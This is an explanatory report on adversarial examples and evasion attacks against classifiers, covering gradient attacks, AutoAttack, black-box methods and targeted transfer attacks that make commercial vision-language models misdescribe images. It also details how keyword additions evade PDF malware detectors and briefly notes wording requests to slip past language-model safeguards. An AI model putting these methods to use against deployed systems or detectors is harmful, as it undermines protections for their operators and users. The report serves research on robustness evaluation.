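# Adversarial examples in high-dimensional spaces and evasion attacks at test time

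## What an evasion attack is and what counts as an adversarial example

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, usually after training on many labelled examples. It may sort photographs by object, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or files into malware and harmless software. In an evasion attack, the attacker deliberately alters an input to make a trained classifier give a wrong answer, without changing the model or its training data. The altered input is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case", and found that networks often give the wrong answer with high confidence. A change to an image can be too faint for a person to notice, while a change to a spam email may be plainly visible as long as the email still works as an advertisement.

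### Inputs as points in space

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. If each number is a coordinate, the image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier is a function *f* that gives a label to every point in that space, including the vast majority that look like television static and resemble nothing in the training data. A neural network typically computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the top two scores tie and the output switches from one class to another.

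The loss is a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high score and large when it does not. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. An evasion attacker leaves the parameters fixed and changes the input to increase the loss.

The size of a perturbation is usually measured in one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, sets the budget for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 photographs, at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ budget lets every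 value move by up to eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by that full amount moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, because negligible changes to thousands of coordinates add up.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

Evasion differs from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data and so changes the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the two by stage, with poisoning happening during training and evasion once the model is in use. Researchers have demonstrated both on spam filters. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, evaded two fixed filters by appending words typical of legitimate mail. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through, and 30 words were enough when the attacker could send test messages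 first. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, instead poisoned the training data with emails full of ordinary vocabulary. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking legitimate mail. Control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make it useless. The rest of this report covers evasion, where the model stays fixed.

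A threat model sets out what an attack may involve. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

An attacker may want to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack), such as getting a face recognition system to accept one person as another. Some attackers want errors in only one direction. For example, a malware author wants malicious files to pass as benign.

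An attacker with white-box access knows the model completely, including its parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can see only the model's outputs or has to work from a substitute model. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers who test defences usually assume it, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, while the reverse is not guaranteed. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer may keep a key secret but should assume that the enemy knows how the system works.

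The attacker's capability is normally expressed as the budget ε, which is quite artificial. An attacker trying to slip malware past a detector doesn't care about ℓ2 distance; the real constraint is that the program has to keep working. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a useful minimum because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. Withstanding those changes proves little about robustness to anything else.

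An attack can make the smallest change that produces an error, or use the whole budget to produce the most confident error available. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal. Finding the smallest change tells a researcher how sensitive the model is. Someone trying to evade a filter would rather have a sample well past the boundary, because one that has only just crossed it fails as soon as the defender tightens the threshold slightly.

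### Three definitions

So far "wrong answer" has carried the definition, and it is ambiguous. Write *f*(x) for the model's output on the original input, x′ for the altered input, and *c* for the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers were comparing *f*(x′) with three different things:

- Prediction change: *f*(x′) ≠ *f*(x). The output differs from the output before the change.
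- Error region: *f*(x′) ≠ *c*(x′). The output is wrong for the altered input as it now stands.
- Corrupted instance: *f*(x′) ≠ *c*(x). The output differs from the true label of the original input.

Take an image of a handwritten 3, and let the attacker alter some pixels.

| What happens | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a 3; output goes from 3 to 8 | yes | yes | yes |
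| Now really an 8; output goes from 3 to 8 | yes | no | yes |
| Now really an 8; output stays at 3 | no | yes | no |
| Still a 3; output goes from 8 to 3 | yes | no | no |

The top row is the case people usually have in mind. In the bottom row, the attacker has corrected a mistake by the model, which still counts as a success under the prediction-change definition. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) notes that under this definition the new output may or may not be correct.

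All three definitions agree when the model classified the original input correctly and the change was too small to alter the true label. Then *f*(x), *c*(x) and *c*(x′) are the same label, so comparing the model's output on x′ with any of them gives the same result. Both conditions nearly always hold for accurate image classifiers and faint perturbations, which is why Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, treat the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

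In theory, the definitions differ most sharply for a perfect classifier, one with *f* = *c* everywhere. It has no error-region adversarial examples because it makes no errors, but it can have plenty under the other two definitions. For example, a few dark pixels might close the loops of a scrawled 3 that is already halfway to an 8. The digit is now an 8, and the perfect classifier correctly outputs 8. The prediction has changed and no longer matches the original label, so the attack succeeds under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, even though the classifier made no mistake. A theorem that even perfect classifiers have adversarial examples can therefore hold only under one of these two definitions, and how alarming it is depends on whether the small change could have altered the true label.

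The discrepancy can also go the other way, making a learned rule look sturdier than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are random strings of bits, with a true rule that answers "yes" when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true list has 10 bits, and the learned rule requires those 10 plus 30 irrelevant ones. The two rules disagree on about one string in a thousand. To change the learned rule's output from "no" to "yes", an attacker must set all 40 bits to 1, which takes about 20 flips on average. But setting only the 10 relevant bits to 1, which takes about five flips, produces an error, because the right answer becomes "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no". The prediction-change definition misses this weakness entirely, and the corrupted-instance definition misses it almost entirely.

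For reasons like this, Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, which is the natural one for asking how close an input is to a mistake. But as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, researchers usually have no labels for altered inputs, so they cannot check *f*(x′) against *c*(x′). Most experiments therefore use the corrupted-instance definition, with a budget small enough that the original label should still apply. Since much of the theory concerns error regions, relating it to these experiments requires assuming that small changes preserve the label.

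### Error rate and robust accuracy

The error set E contains every input that the model gets wrong. The error rate μ(E) is the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution lands in E. This rate is easy to estimate by drawing a few thousand labelled inputs and counting the mistakes.

This figure does not show where the errors are. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would look flawless. But an attacker can search for failures instead of sampling at random, and can find these rare ones if they lie close to ordinary inputs.

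Robust accuracy is, in principle, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change, and Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. In practice, researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly.

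Measured robust accuracy can only err on the high side, because any adversarial example an attack finds is a certain failure, while an attack that finds none may have been too weak to find one that exists. Say a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack breaks 30 of them, for a measured robust accuracy of 60%. If a different attack breaks ten of the remaining 60, the figure drops to 50%. More attacks can lower it further but never raise it, provided that an image counts as broken when any attack succeeds on it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) advises. RobustBench runs a fixed set of four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on the true value, though often one far below it.

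### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, a decade earlier than most papers on deep networks do. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. Each alteration to an email has a cost for the spammer, who looks for the lowest-cost set of alterations that gets the message past the filter and makes them only if the gain is worth it. The budget for alterations therefore has an economic meaning, since a spammer has no reason to rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it stops selling anything. Lowd and Meek followed with their word lists in 2005. They also found that adding words picked at random from a dictionary made a message look *more* like spam, because so many spammers had already tried it.

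These attacks worked on linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear detector of PDF malware. Biggio and Roli recall suspecting that the low rate was due more to the attack, which was suited to linear classifiers, than to the strength of the detector.

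The same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, tested an attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest. The detectors they attacked counted keywords in PDF files. Since removing content can corrupt a PDF, the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear detector almost every time. Nonlinear detectors could also be evaded, though some were harder to evade than others. Neural networks at first seemed much more resistant, only because their score was nearly flat over large regions and gave the search no slope to follow. Adding a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files solved this problem. An attacker with just 100 sample files and a self-built copy of the detector did almost as well as one with full knowledge. Šrndić and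 Laskov later used the gradient method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would turn one class into another, expecting the object's shape or background to change visibly. The changes they found were almost invisible. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, they altered pictures of assorted objects until the network labelled them all as ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They found similarly slight changes that caused misclassification for every network and sample they tried.

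They also compared their perturbations with random noise, using small networks that read handwritten digits. For one network with two hidden layers, perturbations computed separately for each image, with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, reduced accuracy on the training set to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images, so the damage depended far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

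## Computing a perturbation from the model's gradients

An attacker with white-box access can use the model's parameters to compute how the score responds to each coordinate, rather than trying changes at random. For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra give the worst possible change exactly.

### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes computes the score *s*(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and answers "yes" when the score is positive. Adding a change ηᵢ to each coordinate shifts the score by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ, whatever the original input was. An ℓ∞ budget lets each ηᵢ take any value between −ε and ε independently of the others, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The term wᵢηᵢ can reach ε|wᵢ| and no more, and it gets there when ηᵢ is ε with the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible shift is therefore

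ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose the input is a 32×32 colour image with 3,072 values, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The absolute weights add up to 30.72, so the attacker can shift the score by about 0.96. This is enough to flip the answer for any image whose score is within 0.96 of zero, provided that no pixel value is too close to 0 or 1 to change by ε.

If the attacker picks the signs at random, every value changes by just as much, but most of the effects cancel. The shift is then zero on average, with a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The chosen signs produce a shift about 55 times that standard deviation, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, n. If the weights stay the same size as images get larger, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to n, while the typical random shift grows only in proportion to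 √n.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014 and tested it on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Changing every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation had no recognisable connection with the shapes of the two digits.

The best change depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, it is proportional to the weights and shifts the score by ε times the length of the weight vector. In the example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of about 0.28. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), the attacker should use all of it on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight.

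### Gradient descent against PDF malware detectors

A nonlinear classifier has no single list of weights, but the gradient of its score supplies a local one at each input. The attacker takes a small step, computes the gradient again at the new point and repeats. Biggio and colleagues used this method in 2013 for their attack on PDF malware detectors. They wrote *g*(x) for the detector's score, which is positive for files it considers malicious and negative for the rest. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

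minimise *g*(x) subject to *d*(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where *d* is the Manhattan distance between keyword counts, here simply the number of keywords added.

One difficulty is that the descent can wander into a region that contains no real files. Training did little to shape *g* there, so the search may get stuck on a plateau where the score is still positive. An attacker who works from a home-made copy of the detector has a further problem, because the copy and the original may disagree in such places. Biggio and colleagues therefore subtracted a term that estimates how densely legitimate files populate the neighbourhood of x:

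F(x) = *g*(x) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ exp(−*d*(x, xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ that the attacker has collected. A file identical to x contributes 1 to the sum, and more distant files contribute less. With the value they chose, h = 10, a file ten keywords away contributes 0.37 and one 50 keywords away contributes less than 0.01. The parameter λ sets how strongly the search favours resemblance to legitimate files over a low score. Each round of the attack then goes as follows:

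1. Compute the gradient of F at the current x and rescale it to length 1.
2. Move x a fixed distance in the opposite direction, so that F falls.
3. If x is now more than d_max from x⁰, bring it back to the edge of the allowed region.
4. Stop if F has almost ceased to fall.

Keyword counts are whole numbers, so the attacker moves to the neighbouring set of counts that best matches the direction of descent.

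For the test, Biggio and colleagues gathered 500 malicious PDFs and 500 harmless ones, and split them five times into halves for training and testing. The detectors counted about 100 different keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in total. Additions are easy because a program can update a PDF by appending new objects and a new index, as Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019) explain in *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*. Biggio and colleagues measured the share of malicious files that got past each detector when it was set to flag 0.5% of harmless ones.

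They attacked three kinds of classifier. The first was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest margin it can. Five to ten added keywords almost always defeated it. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually "/Linearized", and moved to the next only when the count reached a cap of 100. The density term made this attack less successful because it used up additions on imitating legitimate files rather than on evading the classifier directly.

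The second was an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to training examples, so its boundaries can be curved. Evading it took more additions than evading the linear one, but in at least one configuration the density term made evasion much more likely.

The third was a neural network with one hidden layer. Its score was nearly flat, so the search stalled until the density term provided a gradient to follow. The score is flat because the network's final step squeezes its output *p* into the range from 0 to 1, which multiplies the gradient by *p*(1 − *p*). When the network assigns a 99.9% probability that a file is malicious, that factor is about 0.001.

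The attacker with only 100 sample files sent them to the real detector and trained the substitute on the labels it returned. This attacker did almost as well as one with full knowledge.

One experiment altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear SVM classified it as a 7. The result looked only faintly like a 7 without the density term, but with the term it became a blend of the two digits, which makes it less clear that the classifier was wrong. Malware doesn't raise this doubt, since a malicious file with extra keywords is still malicious.

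### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the linear calculation directly to deep networks. Write L(x, y) for the loss on input x with correct label y. Near x, the loss is roughly a linear function whose weights are the entries of its gradient, so the worst ℓ∞ change should be

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and then uses backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, to find the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The attack takes about as much computation as processing one training image.

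This fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is exact for the two-class linear model. It is only an approximation for a deep network, but it still worked well. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits after changes of that size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's answer with a budget of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. They took these results as evidence that networks are fragile because they are nearly linear, an explanation that a later section examines.

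### Many steps: projected gradient descent

If the loss curves within the budget, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to what happens at the edge. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. In their ℓ∞ version, each step is

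xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, that means clipping each coordinate separately. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. Starting from 100, four upward steps of size 2 take it to 108, and the projection cancels a fifth. If the gradient then changes sign, the value can come back down, whereas FGSM has to commit to a direction at the start.

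The attacker usually starts at a random point within the budget and may repeat the procedure from several others, since gradient steps can lead to a local maximum, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but not the highest within the budget. To see how serious this problem was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, but acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods would rarely find.

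Stronger versions of the attack still made a difference. Mądry and colleagues tested two networks that they had trained on attacked images, and got these accuracies:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
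| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starting points | 89.3% | – |

On CIFAR-10, testing with FGSM alone would have overstated robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. On MNIST, the strongest version of PGD caused more than twice as many errors as FGSM.

### The smallest change: Carlini and Wagner's attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest change δ that makes the network output a chosen wrong class *t*. Gradient descent can't use this requirement directly, because a label either changes or doesn't and so provides no slope to follow. They replaced it with a margin between the network's raw class scores Zᵢ, the numbers that it later converts into probabilities:

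minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × m(x + δ), where m(x′) = max(largest Zᵢ(x′) with i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′); −κ).

The margin m is positive while some other class scores higher than class *t* and reaches zero when class *t* ties with the highest-scoring other class. With κ = 0, lowering m below zero does not improve the objective, so the search then concentrates on making the change smaller. A larger κ produces a more confident error but requires a larger change.

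The constant c sets the weight of the misclassification term relative to the distance term. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and the attack fails, and if it is too large, the distance term has little effect on the optimisation. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find the smallest c that still produced the wrong class. When comparing versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value.

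Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping out-of-range values after each step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searched over v. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel stays in range. At the end they rounded the pixels to the 256 brightness levels of a real image file and checked that the attack still worked.

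Carlini and Wagner's attack worked better with the score margin than with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a particular class. They found that its gradient averaged about a millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was far too large by the end. For MNIST digits and randomly chosen target classes, the changes had an average ℓ2 length of 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the score margin.

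On ImageNet, the finished attack succeeded on all 1,000 test images. When any wrong class would do, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier minimum-distance method. Changing about 6,700 of an image's 268,000 values by one brightness step each gives a length of 0.32. The attack also succeeded every time on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that made the gradients used by earlier attacks so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

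The ℓ∞ version needed a different distance term because the ℓ∞ norm penalises only the largest change, so gradient descent would shrink that change while another grew to become the largest. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fell below it.

Minimum distances also give more information than a test at a single budget. With the distance for each test image, a researcher can compute the measured robust accuracy at any budget ε, which is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a distance greater than ε.

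### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

By 2020 PGD was the most popular way to test a defence, but it often made defences look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss and the reliance on a single type of attack.

Their replacement for PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, big enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks whether to reduce the step size at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on, at shrinking intervals. The algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not halved at that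 checkpoint. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

Cross-entropy can make an attack fail because it depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 0.95, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives 1,000, 700 and 400. The network makes the same decisions, but the probability is now so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the network looks robust.

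Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), logits being another name for the raw class scores. For a correctly classified input, it is

DLR = −(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, the ratio is −3/6 = −0.5 before the multiplication and −300/600 = −0.5 after it. The ratio becomes positive once the network makes an error.

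Their test suite, AutoAttack, is the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. The first two are APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with a version of DLR that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change by treating the decision boundary as locally flat. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries to the model.

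Croce and Hein's results for four published defences show why they didn't just pick the best attack. The columns give each model's accuracy under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The first model is the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, and the others are CIFAR-10 networks from groups led by Atzmon, Pang and Xiao.

| Defended model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
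|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The cross-entropy attack nearly fails against the Atzmon and Pang models, and FAB doesn't break a single image on the Xiao model. Even when several attacks do well, they break somewhat different images, so a model's accuracy against all of them combined can be lower than its accuracy against any one. Random search was the best single attack on the Mądry model. The conjecture by Mądry et al. covered only attacks that use gradients, so this result doesn't refute it, but it shows that PGD with cross-entropy missed errors that a method with less information could find.

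AutoAttack produced lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 models without random components. The gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the original team had run a variant of PGD from 180 starting points with 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with much less computation. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

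### How far to trust a failed attack

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The full version takes a lot of compute, so some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the number of steps and used a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies were about half a percentage point above those on the RobustBench leaderboard, which is tolerable when comparing defences that differ by several points.

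The software can matter much more. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each one 2,000 passes through the model per image. It scored each attack by how close it came, over the whole range of perturbation budgets, to the smallest successful change that any attack had found for each image. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a targeted version of APGD scored 97.6% and FGSM scored 62.9%. PGD was in the top five. No attack reached 100%, which supports Croce and Hein's case for combining several.

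Two implementations of the same attack can get very different scores. On ImageNet, the original APGD code, which used cross-entropy by default, scored 39.1% in ℓ∞, while another library's version, which used DLR, scored 97%. A report that a model "withstood APGD" therefore means little unless it specifies the code and the loss.

Researchers also look at how the loss changes during an attack, on the theory that a smooth rise that levels off indicates a thorough search. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested this idea on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar loss curves, and their gradients changed direction by similar amounts between steps. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better. The study covers one small architecture and one simple dataset,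 but it shows that a smooth loss curve is weak evidence of how robust a model is.

Some defences distort the gradients that attacks depend on. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES, an established training method, can hide useful gradients under some settings, and that faulty gradient calculations exaggerated the robustness of defences that clean images before classifying them.

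Networks with planted errors show most clearly that a thorough search can miss an error. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such networks in *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network makes no errors within a given budget. They needed known errors that attacks couldn't find, so they trained each network to misclassify a few chosen points by a narrow margin and to resist PGD everywhere else within the budget. They then ran PGD from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, followed by AutoAttack, and kept only the errors that both attacks missed. Across 26 networks, the attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted errors.

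These errors occupy tiny pockets. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, moving a planted error by an average of 0.00026 or 0.00073 in ℓ∞ restored the right answer, while the budgets were 0.5 and 0.2. The networks were small, with between 10 and 75 inputs, and their training data were random points with random labels. Ordinary training doesn't reward hidden errors in this way, so we can't infer from the result how common such pockets are in real image classifiers. But the result proves that they can exist, and that a search from a thousand starting points can miss them even in ten dimensions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records that the benchmark has since become part of an annual contest for verifiers. Any program there that declares one of these networks safe almost certainly has a bug.

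## Attacks without access to the model and under physical or file-format constraints

Most real attackers can't compute the model's gradients because it runs on a company's server or inside a sealed product. They can attack a substitute model and hope that the result also fools the target, or they can send the target many inputs and learn from its outputs. Many also face limits that a norm budget doesn't capture, such as having to make a printed pattern work from several angles or keep a malicious program running after they modify it.

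### Transfer from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute model, with the methods of the previous section, and submits the altered input to the target. This often works because separately trained models share many errors, for reasons covered in a later section. Causing a specific error is harder than causing any error, because both models must make the same mistake. Attackers improve their chances by computing the perturbation on several substitutes at once, which makes it less specific to any one of them.

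In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested a targeted transfer attack on commercial vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. They paired each of 1,000 photographs with a randomly chosen target photograph and tried to make the models describe the first as if it were the second. Their substitutes were five openly available vision models, which turn an image into lists of numbers called features. They altered each photograph over 300 gradient steps until its features resembled the target's in all five models. The budget was 16/255 in ℓ∞, twice the RobustBench budget for CIFAR-10. The attacked model then captioned the altered photograph and the target, and the attack counted as a success if another language model rated the similarity of the two captions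 at 0.5 or higher.

In August 2026 they ran the attack on five recent models:

| Attacked model | Better of two earlier attacks | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The new attack's average success rate was 66.7%. On slightly older models, its success rate had been 69.6% for GPT-5.5, 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so there is no clear trend towards robustness. However, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which used different attacks, found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models.

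These rates depend heavily on the budget. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, ran a similar attack on 100 image pairs at three budgets. The attack first sends the target model 121 queries per image to find which regions most affect its description, then computes the perturbation on open models.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
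|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

Success rates also depend on the similarity threshold. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required a similarity of only 0.3, and at 0.5 the rates in the top row fall to 69%, 59% and 31%. The lower threshold seems reasonable, since human annotators agreed with it on 93.7% of 300 outputs from a version of the attack that sends no queries. But comparing rates between papers is risky. When both teams tested an older attack, FOA-Attack, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Jia and colleagues measured 47.4% success with the stricter threshold, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 20% with the looser one. Their tests also differed in prompts, number of images and other details.

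Attackers can also evade language models through text, for example by wording a request so that the model's safeguards don't block it.

### Learning from scores or labels

An attacker who can see the target's output scores could estimate its gradient by changing one coordinate at a time and watching the scores. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a single gradient would take about 150,000 queries. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoided this with random search. Their ℓ∞ attack, which is part of AutoAttack, works as follows:

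1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the change across the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

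If the squares start at 4% of the area of a 224×224 image, they shrink from 45 pixels wide to 3 over a run of 10,000 queries. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters respond to small patches of neighbouring pixels. Throughout the run, the attack also changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, as most successful ℓ∞ perturbations do. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack of its kind.

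Many services return only a label, so the attacker gets no feedback until the label changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, explain how attackers recover a usable signal by measuring *g*(**v**), the distance from the original image to the decision boundary along a chosen direction **v**. The attacker finds this distance by binary search, using each query to check whether a point is past the boundary. Unlike the label, *g* changes gradually with the direction, so the attacker can look for directions that make it smaller.

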